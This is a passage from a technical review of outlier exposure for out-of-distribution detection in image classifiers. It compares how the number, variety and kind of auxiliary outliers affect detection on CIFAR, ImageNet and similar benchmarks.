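Liznerski and colleagues also tested how much variety the outliers need. They kept CIFAR-10 as the normal data and drew outliers from one or more random classes of CIFAR-100. A single class was enough for good detection. For example, a classifier trained only to separate automobiles from beavers was a competitive automobile detector, although the tests contained no beavers. AUROC rose with more classes, but each class also added 500 images, so the rise could come from variety or from number. The binary classifier outperformed HSC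 even with one class, as expected from the crossover at 8 outliers.

### Why so few images might be enough

Classical theory suggests that a few hundred outliers should be too few. A classifier trained to separate normal data from uniform noise can in principle find the region where normal data are dense, but in a space with thousands of dimensions it would need an enormous number of noise samples to surround that region. A few hundred photographs cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

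Ruff and colleagues suggest that photographs are far more informative than noise because each contains features at many scales, from overall colours down to fine texture. To test this, they trained on ImageNet-30 with 64 outliers and blurred the outliers by increasing amounts. Even slight blurring sharply reduced AUROC, which they take as evidence that fine detail matters.

In that test, they blurred the outliers but left the normal images sharp, so a network could separate the two by sharpness alone and learn little about the test anomalies, which were also sharp. This shortcut would lower AUROC whether or not fine detail is what makes outliers useful. In the later study, Liznerski and colleagues removed the shortcut by filtering the normal images, the outliers and the test images alike, and the results for single outliers were quite different.

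### The best and worst single outlier

To find out how much one image can help or harm, Liznerski and colleagues needed to train a new detector for every candidate. Testing a whole collection this way was impossible, so they used an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Pick 64 random images from the auxiliary collection. For each one, train a detector with that image as its only outlier, and record the AUROC on the test set.
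2. Fill each of the 64 places in the next generation by drawing three images at random and keeping the one with the highest AUROC.
3. Replace some images with similar ones. With a probability of 55%, an image gives way to one of its 50 nearest neighbours, by pixel values, among 10,000 random candidates. Occasionally, a pair of images gives way to candidates that are close to both.
4. Train and test again, and repeat for 50 generations.

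To find the worst outliers, they kept the image that gave the lowest AUROC in step 2. One search needed 3,264 evaluations, each averaged over two training runs, and took nine days on a DGX A100. To save time, they trained each detector for only 30 epochs, with no random changes to the CIFAR-10 images and only random cropping for ImageNet. They ran a separate search for each normal class and each detector, using all ten CIFAR-10 classes and the first ten classes of ImageNet-30. The ImageNet detectors were still tested on all 30 classes.

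| Single outlier | CIFAR-10, HSC | CIFAR-10, classifier | ImageNet-10, HSC | ImageNet-10, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 77.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Worst | 43.3% | 31.6% | 39.2% | 26.3% |

HSC does better than the classifier with both the best and the worst outliers. With its best single image, it does about as well as with 32 random ones. The gap between the best and worst outlier can be much wider for a single class than in these averages. When dragonflies were normal, the classifier reached 84.8% with its best outlier and 13.6% with its worst. With the worst one, it gave a random dragonfly a higher anomaly score than a random anomaly about 86% of the time. HSC reached 91.1% for airliners with one image, but only 66.7% for bikinis.

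The search chose images by their AUROC on the test set, so someone assembling an auxiliary set could not count on matching the best figures. In practice, they would not have the anomalies needed to identify the best image. Choosing the highest of thousands of noisy scores also exaggerates the result somewhat.

Good single images do not seem to be extremely rare, though. When Liznerski and colleagues tried many random images and kept the best, HSC reached 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and 79.5% on ImageNet-10, while the classifier reached 68.7% and 77.8%. On ImageNet-10, random search did slightly better than evolution for both detectors.

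### Why outliers with the normal class's colours did worst

Liznerski and colleagues looked through the images that the searches returned and found that those with colours like the normal class's were more common among the worst outliers than among the best. For ships, which often appear against blue water and sky, HSC's best outliers were all brownish outdoor photographs. The classifier's best outliers were a mixture that included greenery, stylised text and a picture that was mostly sky.

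They attribute HSC's preference to its inward pull. Even without outliers, HSC treats images far from the normal ones as likely anomalies, so the most useful outlier is one that teaches it something more. The binary classifier has no such starting point and can benefit from many kinds of image. Its searches returned a varied set, even though they also replaced images with others that have similar pixels, which could in itself make the final images look alike.

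A simplified case suggests how a single outlier can push AUROC below 50%. Suppose a detector measures only how blue an image is, from 0 to 1. Ships score between 0.5 and 0.8, and most other test objects score about 0.3. If the one outlier is a brown field at 0.1, the classifier learns to treat less blue images as more anomalous, and it ranks most anomalies correctly. If the outlier is a deep blue seascape at 0.9, the classifier learns the opposite, so it ranks most anomalies as more normal than the ships and AUROC falls towards zero. HSC is partly protected because it pulls the ships towards its centre, so images on either side of them can get high anomaly scores. This fits the finding that the worst outliers did less damage to HSC.

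The filtering experiments give some evidence that colour matters. Liznerski and colleagues repeated the search after removing almost all detail from every CIFAR-10 image, leaving little but broad patches of colour. The best AUROC for HSC barely changed, from 77.7% to 77.5%. When they instead kept the fine detail and removed the broad colours, the best AUROC fell to 68.8%. So on these small images, a heavily blurred picture gave HSC nearly all the benefit of one good outlier.

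The pattern was weaker on ImageNet-10, where HSC reached 77.2% with only broad colours and 75.0% with only fine detail. The classifier did better with fine detail (77.3%) than with broad colours (73.8%). Colour is therefore a good explanation for HSC's results on CIFAR-10 but only a partial one elsewhere.

Someone with only one or two outliers should avoid pictures that share the normal class's overall colours. Liznerski and colleagues note that earlier work found near outliers useful, and suggest that their finding may apply only when outliers are very few.

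### Where a few hundred outliers fall short

The normal data in these experiments come from one class. Liznerski and colleagues reversed this in a leave-one-class-out test. For CIFAR-10, they treated nine classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, and repeated the test until each class had been the anomaly. They gave the detectors no class labels for the normal images, so an airplane and a frog both counted as normal.

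Both detectors needed more outliers to do well here than in the one-versus-rest test. They also ended at a lower level with the full auxiliary set:

| Normal data | HSC, one class normal | HSC, all but one normal | Classifier, one class normal | Classifier, all but one normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 84.8% | 96.1% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet-30 | 97.3% | 88.3% | 97.7% | 88.2% |

The left-out class can closely resemble a normal class. Deer were the hardest anomalies to detect in CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 77.0% for the classifier, probably because the normal data included horses and other animals. Ships were the easiest, at 92.0%.

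Liznerski and colleagues conclude that a broader normal class needs more outliers. This is plausible, but their curves for the two tests also reflect different training. For the leave-one-class-out curves, they trained for only 30 epochs and removed all random image changes on CIFAR-10 and all but cropping on ImageNet. Each CIFAR-10 outlier therefore looked the same every time it was used, whereas in the one-versus-rest test it varied randomly. That alone could make small sets of outliers less useful, so the curves can't show exactly how many more outliers the broader class needs.

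On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, HSC performed competitively with one outlier and hardly improved with more, while the binary classifier needed a large set to match it. The outliers were images of letters for MNIST's digits and greyscale CIFAR-100 photographs for Fashion-MNIST's clothing. The old argument for enclosing the normal data in a ball does seem to hold for such simple images.

HSC had little need of outliers on Fashion-MNIST, so its success there with only one is less impressive. Deep SVDD reached 86.3% without any, and HSC reached 87.3% with the full auxiliary set. Even with thousands of photographs, the classifier only roughly matched Deep SVDD, ending at 86.4%. Adding more photographs also made little difference in the study's tests on textures and factory defects.

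### Pretrained models: few outliers, or none

All the detectors discussed so far started from random weights. A pretrained network already has features that separate many kinds of object, so it has less to learn from the outliers. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tested how much a handful of outliers could improve detection with such a network.

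They started with a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, pretrained on the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Without outliers, it reached an AUROC of 96.2%, using the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average as the score. The researchers got about 96% when they tried to pick out the CIFAR-10 images by eye.

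They then froze the network's features and trained a new final layer on 110 classes, 100 known and 10 outlier. Unlike the OE objective, this gives the outliers their own classes. An image's confidence score was the sum of its probabilities over the known classes. They repeated the outliers to keep the classes balanced. With one image from each CIFAR-10 class, each outlier appeared 500 times for every pass through the CIFAR-100 training set.

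| Outliers per class | Total outliers | AUROC, no fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 30 | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

Ten images cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%. Fine-tuning on the known classes helped more than adding outliers did, and the fine-tuned network did better with ten outliers than the network without fine-tuning did with a thousand. With the datasets reversed, a hundred outliers (one from each CIFAR-100 class) raised AUROC only from 98.5% to 99.0%, since there was little left to gain.

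The training outliers came from the same ten classes as the test outliers, so these figures don't show that ten images are enough for unknown outliers. A network trained on one frog labelled as an outlier has an advantage in flagging other frogs. The test is fair for the use Fort and colleagues had in mind, in which a team adds each outlier it catches to the training data so that the model will flag similar ones later.

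They applied the same approach to DNA sequences, with 10 known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. Ten examples of each unknown class, 600 in total, raised a pretrained language model's AUROC from about 77% to 86%. These examples too came from the test classes.

Fort and colleagues also tried CLIP without any outlier images. CLIP measures how well a picture matches text, so they gave it the names of the known and outlier classes and added up the probabilities for the known names. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, AUROC was 69.5% with only the known names and 94.7% with both lists. With house numbers as the outliers, adding the word "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. This method again requires the user to know in advance what the outliers will be.

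Liznerski and colleagues removed that requirement a year later. They compared each image with two texts, such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something", and calculated

score = exp(100 · s₂) / [ exp(100 · s₁) + exp(100 · s₂) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are the image's cosine similarities to the first and second text. If s₁ is 0.26 and s₂ is 0.24, the outlier score is 0.12. If the similarities are the other way round, it is 0.88. The method needs the name of the normal class but no training images, normal or anomalous. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned CLIP on normal images and the full set of outliers.

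| Normal data | Classifier from scratch, all outliers | CLIP, no outliers | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet-30 | 97.7% | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| CUB | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, all but one class normal | 86.6% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| ImageNet-30, all but one class normal | 88.2% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

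On natural photographs, CLIP without outliers beat a classifier that used the whole auxiliary collection. Adding outliers to CLIP barely improved results on ImageNet-30 and CUB, but it helped a good deal when the normal data covered many classes. Outliers were essential for handwritten digits, where CLIP alone was little better than chance.

"No outliers" needs qualification because CLIP had trained on 400 million captioned images that probably included many of the test classes. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern, but note that CLIP's developers saw only a negligible average drop in performance when they removed overlapping images in a separate check. That check covered only copies of test images, though. CLIP could still have learned what a frog looks like from other pictures of frogs, which a detector trained only on ships and random photographs may never have seen.

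More recent work continues in this direction. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes that no training samples from the target task are available. According to *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), methods that adapt CLIP with a few labelled images increasingly avoid outside collections and make their outliers from patches or random crops of the ID images. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026), however, still uses outliers from the web. With these and four ID images per class, it trains a small network to choose which layers of a fixed CLIP model to rely on for each image. In this literature, "few-shot" refers to the number of labelled ID images, so a four-shot method may use any number of outliers.

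DINOv2, a pretrained model that learned from images without captions, is now also a serious alternative to CLIP. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares the two on tests where the classes differ only in fine details. On one test, a detector that measures distance to the nearest training images in DINOv2's features had an FPR95 of 17.2%, compared with 29.9% for the CLIP method.

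## How many outliers a multi-class classifier needs

A few hundred outliers can be enough when only one class is normal, but a classifier with ten or a hundred classes benefits from more. In fine-tuning experiments on CIFAR, about 1,000 outliers gave most of the improvement in detection. Increasing the number from 1,000 to 50,000 helped a hundred-class classifier much more than a ten-class one. Beyond roughly 50,000 outliers, their variety seems to matter more than their number.

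### How many outliers a fine-tuning run uses

The original CIFAR experiments drew outliers from a collection of 80 million images, but Hendrycks and colleagues report that they often used only about 1% of it because fine-tuning was so short. They also found that using 50,000 of the images made detection only negligibly worse.

The 1% figure follows from the length of training. Fine-tuning lasted ten epochs of 50,000 labelled images each, or 500,000 in total. The paper doesn't give the number of outliers per batch for CIFAR. One outlier per labelled image would make 500,000 outliers, or 0.6% of the collection, and two would make a million, or 1.3%.

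A larger collection would therefore have made almost no difference to this run. Showing the network all 80 million images once, at one outlier per labelled image, would take 1,600 epochs, and this run lasted ten.

With only 50,000 outliers, each one would appear 10 to 20 times during fine-tuning, so the experiment in effect compared 50,000 images used repeatedly with up to a million different images, most of them used once. Repeating images this often did little harm, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't give the score for the smaller set, so readers can't compare the "negligible" loss with the normal variation between runs.

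Training with outliers from the start gave better detection on CIFAR-10, and over 100 epochs it would use about ten times as many outliers. But it also changes how the network learns its classes, so the extra outliers may not explain the improvement.

### Fewer than 50,000 outliers

In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested smaller outlier sets. They fine-tuned the same type of network as the original CIFAR experiments, also for ten epochs. Each batch held 128 labelled images and 128 outliers from Tiny ImageNet, so every run used about 500,000 outliers, counting repeats. The table gives their results for plain OE, averaged over five test sets, with ID data as the positive class.

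| ID dataset | Distinct outliers | Appearances of each | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | 52.21% | 90.61% | 97.84% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 500 | 16.74% | 97.11% | 99.31% | 95.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 100 | 15.16% | 97.31% | 99.35% | 94.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 12.64% | 97.76% | 99.47% | 94.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 (all) | 5 | 13.76% | 97.53% | 99.43% | 94.51% |
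| CIFAR-100 | None | – | 79.71% | 76.13% | 94.07% | 75.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 500 | 38.40% | 88.93% | 97.17% | 76.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 100 | 33.64% | 89.98% | 97.36% | 75.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 10 | 26.72% | 91.12% | 97.51% | 75.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 (all) | 5 | 27.67% | 91.89% | 97.93% | 75.41% |

On CIFAR-10, 1,000 outliers gave 90% of the reduction in FPR95 that 50,000 gave, and on CIFAR-100 they gave 78%. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 lowered FPR95 by another 4.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 on CIFAR-100, so the classifier with more classes gained more from the larger set.

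These results are compatible with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who compared 50,000 outliers with a larger number, while most of this table covers smaller numbers. Doubling the set from 50,000 to 100,000 brought no consistent gain. FPR95 rose by about a point on both datasets, while AUROC fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on CIFAR-100.

Below 50,000 outliers, however, there is no sign of a plateau. On CIFAR-100, increasing the number of outliers from 1,000 to 5,000 cut FPR95 by 4.8 points, and increasing it from 5,000 to 50,000 cut it by another 6.9. Both steps equal about seven points per tenfold increase. The evidence that the gains stop near 50,000 is therefore a single doubling of the number of outliers in this study and the unquantified result from 2018.

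Zhu and colleagues don't state how they chose the smaller sets. If they drew them at random, 1,000 images would cover about 199 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, so missing classes could not explain the worse results. In another experiment, they kept the outliers that were easiest to recognise as outliers. If they did the same here, a random sample of 1,000 might do better than the table suggests.

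FPR95 also varied widely between test sets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and all of Tiny ImageNet as outliers, it averaged 27%, but it was below 0.1% on iSUN and resized LSUN, 54% on Textures and 77% on Places365. Without outliers, it was 82% on Places365, so the 100,000 outliers barely helped there. An operator who expects photographs of similar scenes should not count on an FPR95 near the average.

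Altering the outliers did not make up for having few of them. Zhu and colleagues' own method changes the pixels of half the outliers in each batch to make the network more confident about them. With 1,000 outliers on CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 only from 38.4% to 36.7%.

### More classes or more images per class

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. CIFAR-100's classes form 20 groups of five, such as fish and household furniture. The table adds the average number of groups that a random choice of classes would cover. Outliers are the positive class for AUPR.

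| Outlier classes | Images, at 500 per class | Groups covered, on average | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 59.2% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 8 | 78.5% |
| 30 | 15,000 | 17 | 85.1% |
| 50 | 25,000 | 19 | 85.3% |

Adding still more classes barely helped. The number of images grew along with the number of classes, so these results alone can't separate their effects. But going from 10 classes to 30 added 10,000 images and 6.6 points, while going from 30 to 50 added another 10,000 images and only 0.2 points. This would be expected if new groups help and more classes from the same groups do not.

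A comparison at a fixed number of images supports this reading. Using all 50,000 training images from CIFAR-100's 100 classes would give an AUPR of roughly 85%. A set of 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images did almost as well as the larger sample, which gave 90.5%. CIFAR-100 comes from that collection, so the two sets have a similar style, but the full collection covers far more kinds of object.

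In the reverse experiment, a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly improved over one trained without any. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a shortage of images is an unlikely cause. It may have been a poor set of outliers because its ten classes cover too little variety, or because they resemble some CIFAR-100 classes.

*DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested variety without using class labels. The researchers used a pretrained network to compute features for each image in 300K Random Images, then used the K-means clustering algorithm to sort the images into six clusters with similar features. They trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with outlier sets of equal size, one drawn evenly from all six clusters and another from a single cluster. The even set gave a much lower FPR95 over six test datasets. With the single-cluster set, more test outliers got scores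 close to those of ID images.

This result shows that variety can matter when the number of images is fixed, but it compares two extremes. It could also depend on which cluster supplied the single-cluster set. The classifiers had an extra output class for outliers instead of OE's uniform target, so the effect may be larger or smaller with plain OE.

Jiang and colleagues also built a third set from the most difficult outliers, those that a classifier was most confident about. One cluster supplied nearly twice as many of these as another. Keeping only the most difficult outliers can therefore unintentionally make the set less varied.

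Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, separated the two factors more thoroughly. They used CIFAR-100 as ID data and ImageNet-RC, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, as outliers, and averaged every result over three runs. They first kept all 1,000 classes and cut the number of images in steps to about 128,000. Detection stayed fairly stable for all the methods they tested.

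They then held the total at 128,000 images and cut the number of classes in steps from 1,000 to 100, which increased the number of images per class from about 128 to 1,280. FPR95 rose significantly for every method. Cutting the number of classes tenfold therefore did much more harm than cutting the number of images tenfold, which did little.

Their smallest set had more than twice the 50,000 images in the earlier experiments, so the finding does not conflict with the losses Zhu and colleagues measured with fewer than 50,000. Someone with 128,000 images in 100 classes should look for new classes before collecting more images of the old ones, but someone with only 1,000 images would probably gain from more images of the same classes.

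### A bound on the error

Yao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why more images cannot replace missing classes. They treat detection as a yes-or-no decision, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

test error ≤ T + A + S + R + √( ln(1/δ) / (2M) ) + β

M is the total number of training images, ID and auxiliary. T is the error on those images, and A is a further error that shrinks as the detector approaches the best possible one for the training distribution. R measures how flexible the chosen type of network is, and β is a constant that depends on the lowest test error any such network could reach.

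The square-root term falls as the training set grows. For 50,000 ID images and δ = 0.05, it is 0.0054 with 1,000 outliers, 0.0039 with 50,000 and 0.0011 with 1.28 million. R usually falls with more data too, although Yao and colleagues treat it as fixed for a given type of network.

Many detectors may be equally good at separating ID data from the auxiliary outliers. The distribution shift error, S, is the largest disagreement on the test distribution between any of these detectors and an ideal one. Adding more images of the same kinds does not reduce S.

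Suppose the ID data are cats and all the outliers are cars. A detector that flags anything with wheels is perfect on the training distribution but accepts a teapot as a cat. A million more car photographs would not rule out this detector, but some teapot photographs would. Adding tractors would increase the number of outlier classes without helping, because tractors have wheels too. New classes reduce S only if they rule out the detectors that do worst on the test data.

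The theorem compares an auxiliary set with one that contains all the same classes plus some new ones. It doesn't cover the choice between more classes and more images per class when the total number of images is fixed, so the experiment with 128,000 images is better evidence on that. The theorem also concerns an upper bound on the error, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

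The formula also doesn't predict the size of the gains. Between 1,000 and 50,000 outliers, the square-root term falls by only 0.15 percentage points, while Zhu and colleagues measured a drop of 11.7 points in FPR95 on CIFAR-100. FPR95 is a different kind of error, but the gap between the two drops is large enough that the other terms must matter too.

### ImageNet-scale auxiliary sets

Yao and colleagues ran a test on larger photographs, with about a million outliers. They used the same split as *OpenOOD v1.5*, with 200 ImageNet-1K classes as ID data and the other 800 as outliers. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, showing it each outlier about 25 times. ID data is again the positive class for FPR95.

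| Test outliers | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, OE | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 70.4% | 59.1% | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| Far | 54.5% | 55.0% | 88.8% | 90.5% |

The gain on near outliers agrees with *OpenOOD v1.5*. On far outliers, AUROC rose here but fell slightly in that benchmark, and FPR95 hardly changed. A million outliers in 800 classes thus gave a modest benefit, smaller than 1,000 outliers gave on CIFAR-100. The number of images probably does not limit OE here.

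In 2026, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet-1K classes as ID data and 800 other classes as outliers. Plain OE had an AUROC of 85.78%, an FPR95 of 69.17% and an ID accuracy of 77.26%. They don't report a score without outliers for this split, so we can't tell from these results how much the outliers contributed.

Their results suggest that the auxiliary set affects which method looks best. With all 1,000 classes as ID data and a much larger auxiliary set, ImageNet-21K_p, their own method had an AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 81.6% for plain OE. With 100 ID classes and 800 auxiliary ones, its AUROC was 80.8%, five points below plain OE's, although its FPR95 was still lower. The ID classes also changed, so the auxiliary set may not be the only cause. Someone choosing between variants of OE should still compare them on the outliers they plan to use.

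Jiang and colleagues varied the size of an ImageNet auxiliary set. They trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes and drew outliers from the other 990. Each epoch used about 13,000 outliers, as many as there were ID images, so 100 epochs used roughly 1.3 million. The table includes a related method that trains on the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number.

| Share of auxiliary set | Distinct outliers, approximately | Average appearances | FPR95, plain OE | FPR95, energy training |
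|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 320,000 | 4 | 26.1% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 630,000 | 2 | 24.2% | 30.6% |
| 75% | 950,000 | 1.3 | 22.2% | 29.9% |
| 100% | 1,270,000 | 1 | 23.8% | 36.5% |

Without outliers, the MSP detector had an FPR95 of 67.0%, so a quarter of the set gave about 95% of the gain from the full set. Plain OE did slightly better with three quarters of the images than with all of them. For energy training, adding the last quarter of the images raised FPR95 by 6.7 points. More images from the same classes are unlikely to do that much harm, so variation between runs probably explains part of the change. That makes the two-point differences for plain OE hard to interpret.

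Using a pretrained network made a much larger difference. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the same ten classes without outliers and got an FPR95 of 23.4% with the MSP score, about the same as plain OE trained from scratch with the full auxiliary set. Fine-tuning CLIP with OE lowered this to 4.1%. That run lasted ten epochs, so it would have used about 130,000 outliers, a tenth of the available images.

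### Whether millions of outliers help

None of these experiments isolates the benefit of going from about a million outliers to many millions. Yao et al. and Jiang et al. come closest because they varied the number of images within one collection, but their largest sets had about 1.3 million. Shen et al. used a larger collection, ImageNet-21K_p, when fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, but did not vary its size.

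Comparisons between collections can make size look more important than it is. When Jiang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with plain OE, FPR95 averaged 47.1% with 300K Random Images and 10.0% with the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-RC. They attribute the gap to the small size of 300K Random Images. But Yao and colleagues found that about 128,000 images from ImageNet-RC, fewer than half as many as in 300K Random Images, worked nearly as well as all 1.28 million. The images' source, variety or resizing is a more likely explanation for most of the gap.

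Wang and colleagues found that a larger outlier set didn't help on CIFAR-10 either. YFCC-15M did slightly worse than 300K Random Images despite having fifty times as many images. The two collections again differ in more than size, so this doesn't show that the extra images were useless.

A direct test could compare one million outlier images with ten million from the same collection, keeping the mix of clusters the same in both sets. A CIFAR classifier trained with one outlier per labelled image would take 200 epochs to use all ten million once. Training on the smaller set would also run for 200 epochs, so each of its images would appear ten times. Ten epochs of fine-tuning would use only 500,000 outliers from either set, so the two results would be almost the same even if the extra nine million images could help.

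## Noise, textures, fractals, generated images or photographs

Varied photographs are still the safest outliers for a classifier of everyday objects. Noise did not help a classifier detect new outliers, and images from early generators helped little or made detection worse. Pictures of textures gave a modest improvement. Images from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, have roughly matched one common set of photographs, and have beaten photographs when the known images were handwritten digits or medical scans.

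### Noise

Noise is the easiest kind of outlier to make, since a computer can draw every pixel at random or add random values to an existing image. Hendrycks and colleagues added Gaussian noise to training images and used the results as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. The paper gives no scores for this experiment.

A classifier that has learned to recognise grain can minimise the OE penalty without learning anything about unfamiliar objects. Noisy training images probably also teach the classifier to be unsure about grainy photographs of its own classes, because a noisy picture of a cat still shows a cat.

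*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple mathematical example of why training outliers that are all alike can fail. The ID points lie in a tight cluster around zero, and the test outliers lie in a tight cluster at a distance α from zero, in an unknown direction. If the training outliers form a single cluster, the best boundary is flat and lies halfway between that cluster and zero. In the worst case, the test outliers are on the opposite side of zero and the detector accepts all of them, so the error is 50% when there are equal numbers of ID points and outliers. If the training outliers instead surround zero in every direction at distance α, the best boundary is a sphere of radius α/2, and the error is zero.

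The outliers in this example can be unrealistic as long as they lie in every direction from the ID data. But no feasible number of noise images could surround the ID data this way, and photographs are more likely to lie in the same directions as real test images.

Training with photographs as outliers can also help a classifier detect noise. In one CIFAR-10 test, Hendrycks and colleagues used noise images in which each pixel value was randomly set to one of two extremes. OE with photographs reduced FPR95 on these images from 47.6% to 0.5%, with outliers as the positive class.

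The benefit was much smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where FPR95 fell from 51.7% to 49.0% on the same kind of noise and from 72.6% to 45.4% on Gaussian noise. The score was part of the problem, since replacing MSP with a score based on all the class probabilities raised AUROC on Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%. An operator who expects faulty sensors should therefore test on noise separately, even after training with a large set of photographs.

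### Fractals

A fractal is a pattern that repeats similar shapes at ever smaller scales, a structure that noise lacks. Fractals contain no objects that could belong to a training class.

PixMix, a method for making classifiers more robust, blends fractals into labelled training images. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, build on it and write the blend as

x* = λ · x + (1 − λ) · x_fractal

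where x is a training image and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The blended image keeps the label of x. A cat covered by a faint fractal still has the label "cat", so the classifier learns to recognise cats despite the clutter.

A whole fractal used as an outlier would have the opposite effect, because OE would train the classifier to be unsure about it. Combining the two uses could cause a conflict, because the classifier would have to call a mostly fractal blend a cat but remain unsure about a pure fractal. ARES draws λ from a Beta(3, 3) distribution, so the fractal makes up more than three quarters of the image in about one blend in ten.

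The outliers in ARES are lists of a network's feature values, not fractals or other images. ARES first changes each training image up to four times, at least once by blending in a fractal and otherwise by a simpler alteration such as rotation. It then mixes the network's features for pairs of these images, fits a Gaussian distribution to the mixtures, and draws outliers from the low-density regions of that distribution.

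Jung and colleagues removed the fractal step to test how much it contributes, using CIFAR-10 as ID data and cropped LSUN scenes as test outliers. FPR95, with ID data as the positive class, rose from 6.00% to 11.25%. This increase is larger than the variation between experiments, in which the full method scored 4.80%, 6.00% and 6.12% on the same test. The step also includes rotations and other alterations, so fractals may not account for all of its effect.

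This experiment does not test whole fractals as outliers, so it is not evidence that an auxiliary set could be made of them. They might work better than noise because their structure is richer, or a classifier might memorise their style just as quickly.

### Textures

The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) contains pictures of surfaces and patterns. Many studies use it as a test set called "Textures". Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues (2023), in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used it for training instead. They argue that a huge web collection is likely to overlap with the training classes and needs careful cleaning, while DTD is small and does not represent specific objects.

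Unlike plain OE, their main method trains a network to give images of the same class similar features, and learns a prototype, or typical direction in feature space, for each class. It pushes the features of outliers away from those of ID images and from every prototype. At test time, an image that is not close to any prototype counts as a likely outlier.

The paper also tests outliers that require no extra images. For each in-distribution image, the method finds the most similar features from a different class and mixes the two sets of features, usually in roughly equal parts. Finally, it fine-tunes an ordinary classifier with outliers using the energy score.

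DTD is one of the ten test sets, which favours the detectors trained on it. The table gives the mean FPR95 with and without DTD, counting ID data as positive.

| Training | CIFAR-10, all ten tests | CIFAR-10, without DTD | CIFAR-100, all ten tests | CIFAR-100, without DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 23.0% | 22.8% | 69.7% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary classifier, textures | 16.6% | 17.6% | 63.0% | 63.6% |
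| Prototypes, no outliers | 14.5% | 14.5% | 55.4% | 54.2% |
| Prototypes, textures | 12.0% | 12.8% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| Prototypes, mixed features | 13.5% | 13.2% | 51.3% | 51.0% |

Textures still helped when DTD was left out of the tests, lowering the ordinary classifier's FPR95 by five to six points on both datasets. With prototypes the gain was smaller, and mixed features gave almost the same result, so the textures added little that the network could not get from its own training images. Using both worked somewhat better. In a shorter training run on CIFAR-10, mean FPR95 over five tests other than DTD was 24.1% without outliers, 21.7% with textures and 20.5% with textures and mixed features.

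The benefit of using pictures of textures extended to test images of objects and scenes. With prototypes on CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell by about five points on each of the three hardest tests, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365. However, it rose from 6.4% to 9.5% on resized LSUN images.

Seifi and colleagues also compared textures with Tiny ImageNet as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and concluded that textures were better. But both sets also served as test sets. Over the other four tests, the two are about equal:

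| Outliers | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 95.8% |
| Textures | 18.9% | 96.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.4% | 96.3% |

The comparison may also underrate Tiny ImageNet. Training on it lowered FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet's own test images only from 35.6% to 33.5%, although an auxiliary set normally helps most with images of its own kind. Zhu and colleagues used the same dataset with plain OE and cut mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 52% to 14%. Their classifier started from a much worse score and was evaluated on different tests, but the difference suggests that the prototype method made little use of the object photographs. Textures might be less effective than these photographs under plain OE.

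### Images from generative adversarial networks

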